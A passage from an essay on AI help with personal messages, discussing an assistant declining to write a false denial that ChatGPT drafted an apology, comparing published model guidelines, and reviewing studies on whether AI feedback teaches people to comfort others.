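> I won't write the denial, but I can help you answer her. You could say: "Yes, I used ChatGPT. I was scared of getting it wrong, and I should have told you." I'd keep the part about being scared only if it's true. What did you most want her to know when you asked for the apology? You could start with that, in whatever words come to you.

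The assistant declines in half a sentence and doesn't lecture him about trust. It then gives him a way to begin, which he may need, since he first turned to a model because he found this kind of conversation hard. Finally, it encourages him to write the rest himself, because a second polished apology, for having used AI to write the first, would probably make things worse.

Now that she has asked, he owes her a truthful answer. When the assistant wrote the apology, it could reasonably assume that he meant it and might tell her about the help. It now knows that the sentence he wants is false and intended to deceive her.

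OpenAI's 2025 rules don't clearly require a refusal. An explicit instruction from the user overrides the default against misleading third parties, and this instruction is explicit. The rules also let a model politely object when a request is against the user's own interests, provided it respects the user's final decision. A model following them might advise against the denial and then write it. Anthropic's standard favors declining more strongly.

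This lie is more serious than the small ones people often ask assistants for, such as a headache to get out of a dinner. The host of the dinner loses almost nothing by believing in the headache, but the girlfriend is deciding how much weight to give his apology. Refusing to write "no" may not stop the lie, since he can type it himself, but he would have to tell it without help and with a truthful alternative in front of him.

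There are exceptions. If the assistant only checked the spelling, the user can truthfully say "I wrote it, and ChatGPT fixed the spelling," and the assistant should help them say so. If the partner asking about the message monitors the user's phone and punishes them for seeking outside help, denying the help may keep the user safe. The assistant should then address the danger instead of honesty between partners.

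### Whether coaching teaches people to write their own

If asking questions helped people get better at comforting others, they would need ghostwriting less. Several interviewees in *From Content to Strategy* thought this had happened to them. Jimmy, who had asked AI for advice at every stage of getting to know his girlfriend, said he had absorbed its lessons and could now handle similar situations alone. Maggie noticed that the AI usually replied with empathy first, then reasons for understanding the other person, then suggestions, and she began to talk to people in roughly the same way.

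People who found the advice helpful also tended to use it less over time. Some said they had learned enough, while others deliberately cut back for fear of becoming dependent. About half of the interviewees thought AI had made little or no difference to their relationships, and most of them planned to keep using it, partly for help with their own feelings. Nobody tested the interviewees' skills, so these accounts can't show that Jimmy comforts people better than he used to. Coco wondered whether she would still sound like a good communicator if she stopped using AI.

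In a randomised trial, Louie and colleagues had 94 novice counsellors practise with a simulated patient, with or without AI feedback on their replies (*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, 2025). Those who got feedback became modestly better at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient said (d = 0.32 to 0.39). Those who only practised didn't improve, and their use of empathy got worse (d = −0.52). Feedback therefore seems to matter more than repetition. But these were trainee counsellors talking to a simulation, so the result may not apply to someone writing to a bereaved friend.

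An AI coach that only grades messages can teach people to write for a high score, as the empathy scores in the HAILEY study probably did. A comment such as "You've given her three pieces of advice and haven't mentioned her mother" shows the writer what to reconsider and leaves the rewriting to them.

Whether an assistant should coach a user in writing depends on the user. Anthropic considers it fine for people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who writes one condolence note a year may reasonably want only the finished note. A volunteer who answers strangers every week has more to gain from learning, so an assistant could offer to comment on the volunteer's own reply before offering to write one.
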